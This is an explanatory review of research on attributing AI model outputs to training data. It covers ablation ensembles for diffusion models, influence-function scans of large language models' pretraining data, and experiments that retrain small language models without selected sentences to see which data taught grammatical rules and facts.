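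Feldman and Zhang scored training images by averaging over thousands of models. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, started instead from one generated image and measured how it would change without each source in turn. They studied diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image by removing the noise in steps.

Dai and Gifford's method uses a diffusion ensemble, a group of diffusion models trained separately on different but overlapping parts of the data. At each step, the ensemble averages the models' predictions. To remove a source, Dai and Gifford switch off (ablate) every model that trained on it and generate the image again from the same noise. None of the remaining models trained on the source, so no trace of it is left.

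The difficulty is removing one source without losing others. Suppose an ensemble has four components, and each source is used to train two of them. Four components form six pairs, so up to six sources can each have a different pair. Switching off components 1 and 2 removes the source used to train only those two. Every other source remains because component 3 or component 4 was also trained on it.

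The number of possible assignments grows quickly with the number of components. In *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024), an earlier version of the work, Dai and Gifford used 22 components for most ensembles. If each source goes to 11 of them, 705,432 assignments are possible. Leave-one-out retraining would need a separate model for every source.

The ensembles performed about as well as ordinary diffusion models on a standard measure of image quality, but produced blurrier images when the training set was small.

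### Attribution decay

For each generated image, Dai and Gifford produced every alternative that results from removing one source. The counterfactual radius is the distance between the original and the alternative that differs most from it. A small radius means that removing any single source would barely change the image.

Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections, and measured the radius for 25 to 100 generated images from each. They measured it with a geometric distance, which compares pixels, and a semantic distance, which compares how another AI model represents the content of the images. Both radii shrank as the training set grew, a trend they call attribution decay. An inverse power law, in which the radius is proportional to the size of the training set raised to a negative power, accounted for 85% of the variation in the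 geometric radius and 59% in the semantic radius (R² on logarithmic scales).

In six ensembles, a source was every photograph of one person instead of a single image, and in two it was every work by one artist. The radius fell with size in these ensembles too. The evidence for artists is weaker than for people because it comes from only two ensembles, one trained on 1,336 artworks and the other on 50,000, drawn from different collections.

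Dai and Gifford tested several other explanations:

- **The ensemble design.** They trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models on sets of 256 and 1,024 handwritten digits, including a separate model for every omitted digit. The radius was again smaller for the larger set.
- **The share of data removed.** One image is a smaller part of a large dataset than of a small one. They therefore divided the digits into 96 random groups and removed one group at a time, so that the share stayed the same. The radius still fell as the total rose from 256 to 8,192.
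- **The amount of training.** The trend remained when models trained on large and small sets went through their data the same number of times.

Attribution decay also appeared in models that follow text prompts or class labels, and with two other measures of image distance. The test with random groups is the most informative of these. Removing a random group of about 85 digits from the largest set changed the output less than removing two or three from the smallest, so dividing influence among more images does not fully explain the decay.

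The radius is normally above zero, because retraining or ablation always causes some small change. Dai and Gifford therefore trained an ensemble on digits whose pixels were only black or white. Of 3,731 generated digits, 14 (about one in 270) had a radius of zero, meaning that no single removal changed any of their pixels. But when a pixel has only two possible values, the model's predictions can shift a little without changing the picture, so a radius of zero does not mean that the sources had no effect on the model.

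A diffusion model can also respond to a removal by becoming less likely to generate a picture, which a comparison based on one sample of noise may miss. Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, define counterfactual memorization for these models as

m(z) = average of [log p(z) with z in the training data − log p(z) without z]

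where p(z) is the probability density with which the model generates the training image z. This shows how strongly a model's tendency to copy an image depends on having trained on it. The counterfactual radius shows how far one particular output depends on any source, whether or not it resembles that source. Sule and colleagues found that the curvature of the loss, here with respect to the image's pixels, helps to show when a model starts copying its training data. It did not predict how often the model would copy a given image.

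### The false attribution rate

Dai and Gifford also tested the common practice of attributing a generated image to the training image that looks most like it. They removed the source of that training image, generated the picture again and checked whether its closest match was still the same training image. If it was, they counted the attribution as false, since the model had not needed the supposed source.

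Some matches change for unrelated reasons, so they corrected for this by removing random sources as well:

false attribution rate = p₁ / p₂

Here p₁ is the probability that the match stays the same after its own source is removed, and p₂ is the same probability after a random other source is removed. For example, if the match stayed the same in 60% of the first kind of removal and 80% of the second, the rate would be 75%. The formula assumes that false matches and unrelated changes are roughly independent, and it caps the rate at 100%.

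The rate rose with the amount of training data across the 24 ensembles. It also rose almost without interruption in two further series of 62 ensembles each, one trained on digits and the other on pictures of clothing. For example, an image from the model trained on 1,336 artworks most resembled *Man in Prayer*, a 15th-century work by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden, and it changed markedly when Campin's works were removed. An image from the model trained on 50,000 artworks most resembled Thomas Jones's *View of Castel Gandolfo*, but it stayed largely the same when all of Jones's works were removed.

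This is good evidence that resemblance alone does not show that an output depends on one particular source. The test used only visual similarity, so the rate does not measure how well influence functions or other attribution methods work. The rate also counts an attribution as false whenever other data can take the source's place.

### When any of several sources would do

In *When AI art has no author* (2026), MIT's account of the work, Dai argues that if removing a piece of data leaves the output unchanged, "then that piece of data didn't affect the output". If this is true of every piece, Dai says, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any one of them.

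The first step fails when several sources are each sufficient. Suppose two photographers took almost identical pictures of a lighthouse, and a model can reproduce the scene after training on either one. Removing either picture alone has zero effect because the model can still learn the scene from the other, but if both are removed, it can't reproduce the scene. The two zero effects therefore don't show that the lighthouse came from neither picture. Similarly, in the two-weight model with ten copies of an example, each copy seemed to matter little, although the stored value depended entirely on the ten.

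Philosophers call this problem overdetermination. It is a problem for any account that defines a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened. Dai and Gifford adopt such an account, citing David Lewis's 1973 article "Causation". Their conclusion is easier to defend if it means only that nobody can single out one source. The two pictures together are responsible for the lighthouse, even though neither photographer has a better claim to it than the other.

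The credit a source receives depends on what else is missing when a researcher removes it. The table shows each source's score when any one of them is enough to produce the output and nothing else can produce it.

| Method | Each of 2 sources | Each of 10 sources |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out one source | 0 | 0 |
| Random subsets of 70%, as in Feldman and Zhang | 0.30 | 0.00002 |
| Random subsets of 25%, as in Zhang and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.08 |
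| Shapley value | 0.50 | 0.10 |

If either of two sources is enough to produce an output, and each model is trained on a random 70% of the data, removing one source changes the output only when the other is also missing, which happens 30% of the time. With ten such sources, the other nine must all be missing, which almost never happens. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, adds the sources in every possible order and credits the one that first makes the output possible. Only this rule always gives scores that add up to the whole effect, but computing it exactly would require training models on an enormous number of subsets.

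Removing whole groups avoids the problem if the group contains every sufficient source. In the 2024 version of their work, Dai and Gifford removed all training images of one kind, such as every picture of a particular digit, and the models then generated far fewer images of that kind. Ablation and ordinary retraining gave similar results. The pictures of 7s are necessary as a group for drawing a 7, even though no single one is.

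The groups in the main experiments were less suited to finding such dependence. Random assignment spread similar digits across many of the 96 groups, so no group held all the digits of one shape. Grouping by artist is better, but painters share styles, and one artist's works may appear in a web collection under other people's names. A model could reproduce a famous painting from thousands of posters and parodies, and removing everything labelled with the painter's name might change the output little. The output would then have a small radius even though it was a recognizable copy.

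Dai and Gifford acknowledged in 2024 that they had not studied removing several sources together. Testing every combination is impossible in practice, since 50,000 images form about 1.25 billion pairs alone. The ensemble design also limits how many sources can be removed at once. If each source went to 11 of 22 components, removing two would leave about five or six components, and removing ten would usually leave none. To remove larger groups, researchers would have to choose the groups before training and treat each as a single source.

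### The authors' replies and the limits of the design

Dai and Gifford state that their result concerns leave-one-out attribution and does not rule out attribution to larger groups. They add that most existing methods appear to succeed because researchers test them by removing large amounts of influential data at once. Treating the whole training set as one source is a trivial solution, since every output is attributable to it. Dai and Gifford leave open whether there is a useful grouping smaller than the whole set but larger than a single artist or person.

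To explain attribution decay, they conjecture that large datasets contain the features a model needs many times over, so the rest of the data can replace any missing part. If so, removing duplicates might make outputs easier to attribute. This explanation supports the objection, because outputs would then have many interchangeable sources rather than none.

Dai and Gifford's broadest claim, that attribution to a responsible unit of data is "practically impossible" for current diffusion models, goes beyond what they measured. Their largest training set had 162,770 images, while some commercial models train on about a billion. In the 2024 version, they extended the trend to 100 million images and predicted a radius too small to see, but 100 million is about 600 times the size of their largest set.

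The ensemble may also respond to removal differently from a commercial model. Each component trains on only part of the data, and averaging can weaken the influence of an image that some components have memorized and others have never seen, which would make outputs seem less dependent on single images. But switching off many components at once also changes the output for reasons unrelated to the missing source, which would make the radius larger. Decay also appears in the 1,282 ordinary models, so it is not just a product of the ensemble design, but those models cover only digits and training sets of up to 1,024 images.

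Rare copies are a further exception. Dai and Gifford note that earlier research extracted near-identical copies of training images from models trained on about a billion images, at a rate of around one in a million. An experiment that examines at most 100 images per ensemble would almost certainly miss cases that rare. Gizmodo reported that outputs stay the same when a human artist's work is removed from the training data, even if they "look exactly like" it. The study shows that this can happen, but not that it holds for every copy. Dai and Gifford propose checking individual outputs and discarding any whose radius is too large.

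### Whether language models behave the same way

According to MIT's account, it is an open question whether attribution decay also occurs in large language models. Dai and Gifford expect it may, because they attribute the decay to redundancy in the data rather than the type of model. Zhang and colleagues' results also suggest this, since most of the texts they examined were barely influenced by any single document. But they did not vary the size of the training set, so they did not test whether influence declines as the data grows.

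An ensemble of language models could average its components' next-token predictions in much the same way, and developers could switch off components to remove a document. The distance between outputs would be harder to interpret. If the model always chooses the most probable token, many removals would leave a text unchanged, so a radius of zero would be more common than for images. In other cases, one different word early on could change much of the text that follows, and the radius would be large even though the missing document had only affected a close choice between two words.

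The deletion experiment by Liu and colleagues provides evidence that the inference from single removals can fail for text. A model trained without any exact copies of the memorized passages could still complete many of them, but a model trained without the near-copies either could complete almost none of those. Someone who removed only the exact copies might have wrongly concluded that those passages did not depend on stored text.

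## Scanning the training data of large language models for influence

Nobody can retrain a large commercial language model thousands of times to see which documents it depends on. Researchers instead estimate how much each of several million training documents influenced a finished model's answer, then read the documents that rank highest. These studies are observational, since the researchers remove no data. They have to judge from the scores and the text of the top documents whether the model used a skill or stored content.

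### How a scan works

Grosse and colleagues scanned training data for four Anthropic models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters. Each query was a prompt and a completion, and they measured how training sequences influenced the log-probability of the completion. They estimated the curvature once for each model with EK-FAC, then applied the influence formula to each pair of a query and a training sequence.

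Most of the computation goes into the gradients of the training sequences. Calculating them for the whole training set takes about as much compute as training the model, and a simple scan would repeat that work for every query. Grosse and colleagues sometimes saved time by scoring only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query. This filter misses text with the same theme but different wording, so for most scans they used at least 10 million unfiltered sequences of 512 tokens each. They computed each sequence's gradient once and compared it with dozens of queries at the same time. Even so, they scanned only a fraction of the training data.

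A score of 1 means that one more copy of the sequence in the training data would make the completion about 2.7 times as probable.

### Concentration and famous passages

In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12 to 52% of all positive influence, depending on the query. But 1% of a scan this size is tens of thousands of sequences. For eight queries to the largest model, scores above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1. Learning completions this long from scratch would take a much larger increase in probability, so Grosse and colleagues concluded that the model had learned them from many examples together.

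Every sequence could also score low if the training data contained many copies of a text. Grosse and colleagues therefore looked for copying directly, by comparing an AI assistant's answers with training sequences that shared many words with them. Apart from famous quotations and prompts designed to elicit memorized text, they found no clear case of the assistant copying a sentence or following the ideas of a whole paragraph.

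They also checked that a scan can detect memorization. They ran six queries in which the model continued a famous passage, such as the Gettysburg Address or the first sentence of *Anna Karenina*. Each time, the most influential sequences contained the passage.

Grosse and colleagues recognized the recitations by reading the top sequences and comparing their content with the model's output. They could not have done so from the scores alone. The top sequence scored 0.452 for the Gettysburg Address but only 0.009 for the Tolstoy sentence, perhaps because the model already predicted that sentence almost perfectly and had seen it in many places. The top score was much higher, at 0.081, for a word problem about selling clips, which the model solved step by step. That score went to a passage on calculating averages.

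### More abstract matches in larger models

The clips problem also shows how the influential text changed with model size. For the smallest model, Grosse and colleagues show a passage from a lawsuit over an elevator accident, which shares only the word "clips" with the problem. For the largest, they show the passage on averages, which adds up how many friends several girls have and divides by the number of girls.

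They found the same change in programming when they gave the models part of a binary search, a standard method for finding an item in a sorted list, with its variables renamed A, B, C and D. One influential training sequence for the smallest model merely repeated those letters, while one of the most influential for the largest model was a binary search in another programming language. In the smallest model, English sequences that influenced an English query had almost no influence on its Korean and Turkish translations, but their influence on the translations grew with model size.

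The influence of English texts on Korean answers is some of the best evidence in the study for general skills, since shared words can't explain it. The printed examples are weaker evidence because Grosse and colleagues selected them. They usually left out sequences whose influence came from only a few tokens, because these often seemed irrelevant. They don't know whether such sequences are errors or real influences. For the binary search, they chose the third-ranked sequence because it was interesting.

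Model size mattered less for simple facts. For completions such as "Inflation is often measured using" followed by "the Consumer Price Index", the 100 most influential sequences often contained the information needed at every model size. In the largest model, influence on facts and quotations was concentrated in the upper layers, near the output, and influence on mathematics and programming in the middle layers.

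### Sensitivity to word order

Grosse and colleagues noticed that sequences influenced the completion "George Washington" only when the phrase about the first president came before his name. They tested this with invented facts, such as "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff". Reworded versions stayed influential as long as the name came last. When the name came first, the influence fell sharply, and deleting the words about the presidency made no further difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone.

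Sensitivity to word order does not show that an output was stored, because translation works on new sentences and showed the same pattern. Texts with English followed by Mandarin strongly influenced an English-to-Mandarin translation, and the same texts in the opposite order had much less influence. So although a person who learns that Pfaff was the first president can answer the question in either direction, the Pfaff result does not establish that the model stores word sequences rather than facts. Grosse and colleagues also acknowledge that models could learn to generalize across word orders in ways that influence functions miss.

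### Facts and calculations compared

Ruis and colleagues compared factual recall with reasoning in two of Cohere's Command R models, which have 7 billion and 35 billion parameters and were trained on the same data. Each model answered 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The 7B model's reasoning questions were 20 two-step arithmetic problems, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and 20 questions asking for the slope of a line through two points. The 35B model received the same slope questions and 20 linear equations, such as 5x + 21 = 91.

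They scored 5 million documents (2.5 billion tokens) sampled evenly across training. They then divided each score by the amount of information in the model's answer so they could compare long answers with short ones.

Ruis and colleagues report three signs that the models used a general procedure for the reasoning questions: documents had similar influence on different questions of the same kind, each document had less influence, and the answers rarely appeared in the most influential documents.

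**Similar influence across questions.** For every pair of questions, the researchers calculated the correlation between the two questions' influence scores across all 5 million documents. For the 7B model, the correlation averaged 0.32 among slope questions and 0.06 among factual questions. The researchers also counted the pairs of slope questions that had a higher correlation than any pair made up of a slope question and another kind of question.

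| Questions | Model | Pairs above that level |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 35B | 138 of 190 |
| Slopes | 7B | 120 of 190 |
| Two-step sums | 7B | 84 of 190 |
| Linear equations | 35B | 34 of 190 |
| Facts | 7B | 5 of 780 |
| Facts | 35B | 0 of 780 |

The evidence is strong for slopes but weak for linear equations. Ruis and colleagues accept that superficial similarities can explain most of the correlation among the equations and note that the model was also less reliable at solving them.

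Documents usually had less influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones, relative to the information in the answer. Influence also varied less between reasoning questions than between factual questions, where it depended more on whether the sample happened to include a relevant document.

This sign is less convincing, because documents also had higher and more variable influence on the control questions than on the reasoning questions. One control question was "The slope of the line is -22. What is the slope of the line?", which the model can answer without a stored fact or a calculation. Something else about worked solutions, such as their length or predictable wording, may therefore lower the influence of each document.

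Ruis and colleagues searched for the answer to each question in its 500 most influential documents, using keywords and a larger language model, and checked the matches by hand. They found the answer for 55% of the factual questions with the 7B model and 30% with the 35B model, whose questions were more obscure. For reasoning questions, they found 7.4% of the answers with the 7B model and none with the 35B model, even though they also counted answers whose steps were in separate documents.

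The sample did contain some of the reasoning answers. For 13 of the 20 two-step sums, the researchers found documents that contained the result of a step but ranked below the top 500 for influence.

Two documents illustrate the difference. A trivia list that gives the height of Mount Everest ranked first for the Everest question, but it was among the top ten for only four of the 40 factual questions. Another of those four asked for the largest ocean, which the list also names. A page of exercises on the order of operations ranked second for (5 − 3) × 12. It contains 5 − 3 = 2, but it was among the top ten for 11 of the 20 sums, so it probably mattered because it demonstrates the method.

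The slope questions provide similar evidence. Documents explaining how to calculate a slope, in a formula or in code, appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 questions with the 7B model and for all 20 with the 35B model.

### The role of code

Code was far more common among the influential documents for reasoning than in the training data overall. Documents from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites with many programming questions, were about 50 times as common in the top 50 documents for the 7B model and 62 times as common for the 35B model. Further down the ranking, other code was about twice as common as expected.

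Code was as over-represented at the bottom of the ranking, among the documents that most reduced the probability of the answers, as it was at the top. It was also over-represented for control questions that required no reasoning. The scan therefore shows that code can strongly raise or lower the probability of this type of text, but not what models learn from code or whether that includes reasoning. Ruis and colleagues leave open what makes code influential.

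### Tracing facts through a whole training set

Both of these scans covered only part of the training data. Chang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a public collection of web text and scanned all 365 million passages for 5,415 facts. They used TrackStar, which turns each gradient into a short summary that they can store and reuse:

1. Divide the gradient for each weight by its typical size during training, so that a few unusually large values do not dominate.
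2. Compress the result into 65,536 numbers by random projection.
3. Correct for curvature, and reduce the components that all the factual queries share, such as those related to their common sentence pattern.
4. Scale the result to a length of 1, so that a passage can't rank highly just because its gradient is large.

The score is the similarity between the summaries of the query and the passage. In a version of the method without the curvature correction, removing the final scaling cut the share of facts with a supporting passage in the top ten from 39% to 1.5%, and long, irrelevant passages dominated the ranking.

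BM25, the standard word search, was better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact. It placed one in the top ten for 84.5% of the facts, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar. But when Chang and colleagues trained the model for one extra step on a retrieved passage, the probability of the right answer rose by an average of 2.11% with TrackStar's passages and 0.83% with BM25's.

The influential passages that did not contain the fact often supported a guess. The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and the top passage was about a different man named Alemayehu. For a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage gave only his birthplace, Amsterdam. Other passages were noise, such as an advertisement for a comedy podcast that ranked first for Cadillac's founding in Detroit.

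Chang and colleagues conclude that influence and factual support are different, although part of the gap may come from shortcomings in their method. They also found that the two aligned more closely as models grew and trained for longer, and suggest that more capable models rely more on text that states the facts. Smaller models have learned fewer facts and may have to guess more often, which would also produce this trend.

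These results weaken the case for inferring skill when the answer is missing from the passages that attribution retrieves. Even with the entire training set available, TrackStar failed to place a supporting passage in the top ten for almost half of the facts. A model that guesses a place of death from a first name is also using neither a stored answer nor a reliable procedure.

Supporting passages were less prominent for facts that appeared at least 10,000 times in the data. Some of these queries were badly formed, but Chang and colleagues also suggest that the model learned such facts early, so their gradients were small by the end of training. The same could be true of 3 × 7 = 21, so documents containing that line could rank low even if the model had memorized the answer from them. This does not always happen, since the top document for the Everest query contained the answer, and that fact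 is very well known.

### Do the patterns show procedural knowledge?

Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models reason by combining procedures learned from many documents rather than retrieving answers. The correlations are their strongest evidence, but the format of the answers explains some of them. Two slope answers that were identical except for their numbers had a correlation of 0.89. Another pair, which used the same method and reached the same result, had a correlation of only 0.55 when one answer had fewer line breaks. Two unrelated factual questions, about the symbol for gold and the name for a housefly larva, had a correlation of 0.63, apparently because both answers were short and put the key word in quotation marks.

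The control questions were meant to rule out such explanations. They mostly had low correlations with the reasoning questions, so a shared topic and similar prompt wording are not enough to produce a high correlation. But the control answers contained little or no working, whereas the slope answers often followed the same steps in the same layout. The controls therefore can't separate knowledge of how to calculate a slope from knowledge of how a written solution usually looks. A better test would compare answers that use the same method in different formats with answers that use different methods in the same format.

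*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) describes a related post-training experiment that kept the procedures the same but varied the form of the problems, for example between code and ordinary language. Models generalized effectively when they could draw analogies from very similar training examples. Format and procedure may therefore be hard to separate in the models as well as in the scores.

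*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that training models first on abstract procedural data improved their results on two tests of commonsense reasoning. This makes Ruis and colleagues' explanation more plausible, but it does not show what their models relied on to solve a particular sum.

A further problem is that Ruis and colleagues searched only a sample of the training data, which they acknowledge could reverse their conclusion. If the models depended on rare documents for reasoning, a sample could miss them and leave only weakly influential ones. Wu, Sachan and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning*, say that good procedural text is rare on the web, so a sample could also miss important sources of the procedures. Ruis and colleagues reply that the top documents were clearly relevant, that many intermediate answers were in the sample but ranked low,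 and that a model is unlikely to need rare documents to subtract and multiply small numbers. Their reply is persuasive for the arithmetic but less so for the slope questions and equations, where they found low-ranking documents for only three reasoning steps.

The two models also gave very different rankings. On the 36 questions they shared, the correlation between their scores averaged 0.02. Even for the question about the capital of Belgium, which both answered in the same words, it was only 0.19. Ruis and colleagues take this to mean that the larger model relies on different data. Noise could also produce such low correlations. For one slope question, the larger model's top document was a table of lunar eclipse times for an island in Kiribati. Noise alone would not make a model's rankings for different slope questions correlate with one another, but it does make individual rankings hard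 to trust.

### From the loss to correct answers

The scores estimate how much a document raises the probability of the whole written answer, not whether the answer is correct. In the solution to (7 − 4) × 7, only a few tokens depend on the calculation. The rest belong to phrases such as "let's evaluate the expression inside the parentheses". A document could score highly by making those phrases more likely without helping the model subtract. Ruis and colleagues noticed that the numbers seemed to have little effect on the correlations. They suggest that the attention layers may determine the numbers. These layers carry information between positions in a text, and the scan mostly left them out.

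To check whether the influence scores are related to accuracy, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 examples from DROP, a reading test that includes counting and arithmetic. They then removed the examples with the most influence on 50 test questions and fine-tuned the original model on the rest, five times for each setting. Accuracy was 38% after they removed the 2,000 most influential examples, compared with 57% after they removed 2,000 at random. When they chose the examples with a simpler method that compares gradients without correcting for curvature, accuracy was 43%. On RACE, a multiple-choice reading test, removing the 2,500 most influential of 10,000 examples reduced accuracy to 74%, compared with 81% for random removal.

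The test shows that influence on the loss can identify examples that matter for correct answers, but not that the pretraining rankings are right. Fine-tuning examples are few, recent and similar to the test questions, while the main scan covered documents from all of pretraining. The test also removed a quarter of the examples at once, so it gives little evidence about the effect of any single one. Ruis and colleagues call the same experiment on pretraining data for a 7-billion-parameter model "incredibly computationally expensive", so researchers have turned to smaller models to test such rankings by retraining.

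## Removing chosen data and retraining small language models

Retraining is practical when the model is small. In late 2026, three groups trained language models of 67 to 356 million parameters from scratch, then trained them again without chosen parts of the data. This let them test whether the text that influence methods had picked out affected what the models learned.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions find the sentences from which a model learned a grammatical pattern or a fact. William Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, looked for sentences that help a model learn a grammatical rule without being examples of it. (This is not the Dai of the image ablation study.) In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues followed models as they learned two-step arithmetic.

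### Comparing a correct and an incorrect sentence

Suppose a researcher wants to know which training sentences taught a model to prefer "The boy hurt himself" to "The boy hurt herself". An ordinary influence query on the first sentence could also turn up text about boys and injuries, because such text makes several words of the sentence more probable. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore calculate the influence of each training sentence z on both versions and subtract:

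contrast(z) = influence of z on the correct sentence − influence of z on the incorrect sentence

The two versions differ in only one feature, so whatever remains after the subtraction should concern that feature. A news report about an injured boy should raise the probability of both versions about equally, so its contrast should be close to zero. A sentence like "The king crowned himself" mainly raises the probability of the correct version, so its contrast should be high.

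Dai and colleagues build the subtraction into the query. For each pair of sentences, they define a margin m, which is the log-probability of the correct sentence minus that of the incorrect one. The model gets the pair right if m is positive. Influence functions need a quantity that changes smoothly with the weights, and accuracy jumps from wrong to right, so they use this loss instead:

loss = −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

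The gradient of this loss is the gradient of the margin multiplied by −σ(−m). That factor has a size of 0.5 when the margin is 0 and about 0.02 when the margin is 4, so the hardest pairs get the most weight. Dai and colleagues average the loss over 307 to 462 pairs for each rule, so their query represents the rule in general. Sindlinger and colleagues instead rank training sentences separately for each pair.

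### Finding the sentences that taught a pattern

Sindlinger and colleagues remove every sentence they can find that has a certain property, then train one model on the full data and another on what is left. They check that the second model has lost the ability being studied. They then test whether influence functions, applied to the model trained on the full data, rank the removed sentences highly.

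They chose four grammatical patterns that depend on a small set of words or a rare type of sentence:

- quantifiers after "there", as in "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars"
- reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself"
- words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation or a question, as in "I'm not playing anymore"
- questions that keep "which" next to its noun, as in "Which girls ran?" but not "Which ran girls?"

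The facts came from a set of 7,731 relations between two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland. A model counted as knowing a fact only if it ranked the right answer first for all three wordings of the question. The test included only facts whose two entities appear together in at least ten training sentences, which left 601 facts for a model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text and 3,221 for one trained on Wikipedia.

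The table shows results for the largest models. Guessing would score 50% on the grammar tests and almost zero on the facts. Top-10 precision is the share of the ten highest-ranked training sentences that contain the pattern, or both entities of the fact. The table gives this figure for the best of three influence methods.

| Property | Accuracy with all data | Accuracy after removal | Top-10 precision |
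|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% |
| "Anymore" and similar words | 86.0% | 54.0% | 51% |
| "Which" questions | 58.7% | 44.5% | 50% |
| Reflexive pronouns | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |
| Facts, openly licensed text | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% |

The precision figures cover only queries that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, because only these queries give evidence that the removed sentences mattered. Some samples are small, with 33 queries for "anymore" and similar words and 52 for facts in the openly licensed text.

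K-FAC was the best method for all four grammatical patterns, while TrackStar was slightly better for facts. A plain comparison of gradients was consistently the weakest. Contrasting the correct sentence with an incorrect one was essential for reflexives and for words like "anymore". For the other patterns and for facts, ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone gave similar results.

The loss of accuracy is hard to interpret. To remove reflexives, Sindlinger and colleagues deleted every sentence that contained a word such as "himself", so the model trained on the filtered data had never seen these words. It could fail the test even if it had learned the general rule that a pronoun agrees with its subject. The filter for quantifiers, by contrast, removed too little. In a hand-checked sample, it missed 22% of the sentences it should have caught, which may explain why the model trained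 on that filtered data still scored 91.3%.

BM25, the word search, found reflexives with 100% precision. The two sentences in each pair differ only in the pronoun, so subtracting their BM25 scores amounts to little more than searching for that pronoun. High precision can therefore come from matching words alone. The influence rankings for reflexives also depended heavily on the particular word. Among the top sentences that contained a reflexive, 96% had the same one as the query. An agreement rule should also draw on sentences with "herself" and "themselves", but the contrast between the paired sentences may hide this, because a sentence with "herself" also supports the incorrect version.

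A method with low precision may still be working. Sindlinger and colleagues examined the other top-ranked sentences and found that most were still relevant to the pattern. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, but it does have a pronoun that agrees with "the boy". They did not remove such sentences to test whether the sentences mattered, but Dai and colleagues did something similar.

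### Evidence for a rule without examples of it

Earlier researchers had deleted every example they could find of a grammatical construction from the training data, and models still learned the rule. The models must therefore have learned it partly from other sentences, but nobody knew which ones. Dai and colleagues call examples of the construction direct evidence and the other helpful sentences indirect evidence.

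One of the 15 constructions concerns sentences such as "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves". The model has to link "themselves" to "patients" rather than to the nearer noun "couch". A sentence counts as direct evidence for this rule if it has a reflexive and its subject contains a relative clause. One highly ranked sentence, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", has a reflexive that agrees with its subject but no relative clause.

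The experiment had five steps:

1. Train five models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences, each from different starting weights.
2. Rank all the training sentences by their influence on the pairs that test a rule.
3. Set aside the direct evidence, using filters based on grammatical structure and word lists, and take the 60,000 highest-ranked sentences that remain, about 2.5% of the data.
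4. Delete those 60,000 sentences and retrain from the same starting weights, with the remaining data in the same order.
5. Test the new model on sentence pairs that played no part in the ranking.

For comparison, they also deleted 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency, and 60,000 sentences that BM25 selected for sharing words with the test pairs. Altogether they retrained 270 models.

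For every rule in every model, deleting the indirect evidence reduced accuracy more than deleting the matched random sentences. The additional loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Deleting the BM25 sentences reduced accuracy much less, so shared vocabulary does not explain the effect.

The direct evidence stayed in the training data throughout. For the rule that a verb must agree with its subject even when another noun comes between them, about 18% of the training sentences were direct evidence, and the models were trained on all of these more than 400,000 sentences. Accuracy still fell to 80.4%, compared with 90.1% after random deletion. Examples of the construction were therefore not enough to maintain the models' accuracy on the rule.

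The effect was also specific to each rule, so the sentences were not just good general training text. Deleting a rule's own indirect evidence lowered accuracy on that rule by a median of 11.4 points, while deleting another rule's evidence lowered it by 0.3. Related rules depended partly on the same sentences, since deleting one rule's evidence lowered accuracy on other rules in the same grammatical category by an average of 2.2 points, compared with 0.4 for rules in different categories.

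The indirect evidence also shared grammatical structure with the constructions. For the 11 rules where a comparison was possible, it met the filter's structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the matched random sentences. It shared words with the test pairs only slightly more often than the random sentences did.

Some filters remove a construction only when it contains words from the test, so direct examples of the rule can remain in the training data. For agreement between "this" or "those" and a noun, the indirect evidence includes "It is not positioned to compete with those products", which is a direct example with a noun that is not on the filter's list. In such cases the experiment shows that the model can apply a rule learned from some words to others. That is still a sign of a general skill, but it does not show that the model learned the rule from different constructions.

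Dai and colleagues also deleted 60,000 random examples of each of the five constructions common enough to have that many. This did less harm than deleting the indirect evidence. For a rule about phrases such as "at least", accuracy was 71.3% without the examples and 40.1% without the indirect evidence. However, the comparison is biased towards indirect evidence, because the researchers chose those sentences for their high influence but picked the examples at random.

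After the deletion, some models scored far below chance, which is 50%. On sentences like "It's herself who Karen criticized", accuracy fell from 55% to 6%. A model that had only forgotten the rule should score closer to 50%, so this one had come to strongly prefer the wrong version. The largest losses tended to be on rules the models had barely learned, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that for these rules the deletion may have shifted preferences about the wording of the test sentences. Losses on well-learned rules were smaller but are easier to interpret. For example, accuracy on agreement between "this" or "those" and a noun fell from 94% to 86%.

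In both grammar studies, the share of direct examples near the top of the ranking varied similarly across rules. For quantifiers after "there", Dai and colleagues found that 90% of the 100 most influential sentences were examples of the construction. For their four rules about reflexives and pronouns, the share was at most 18%. Sindlinger and colleagues used different models and training data, and also had their highest precision for quantifiers and their lowest for reflexives. How much influence direct examples have therefore seems to depend on the rule, so a single cut-off for "skill" would not suit every rule.

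### Facts that survive the removal of their sources

Sindlinger and colleagues found that a fact was harder to remove than a grammatical pattern, even though fewer sentences state it. They removed all the sentences they could find that mentioned both entities of a fact the model had learned. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one of the two, unless that entity occurred in 30,000 sentences or more. Accuracy fell by only 3.7 points for the openly licensed text and 3.2 for Wikipedia.

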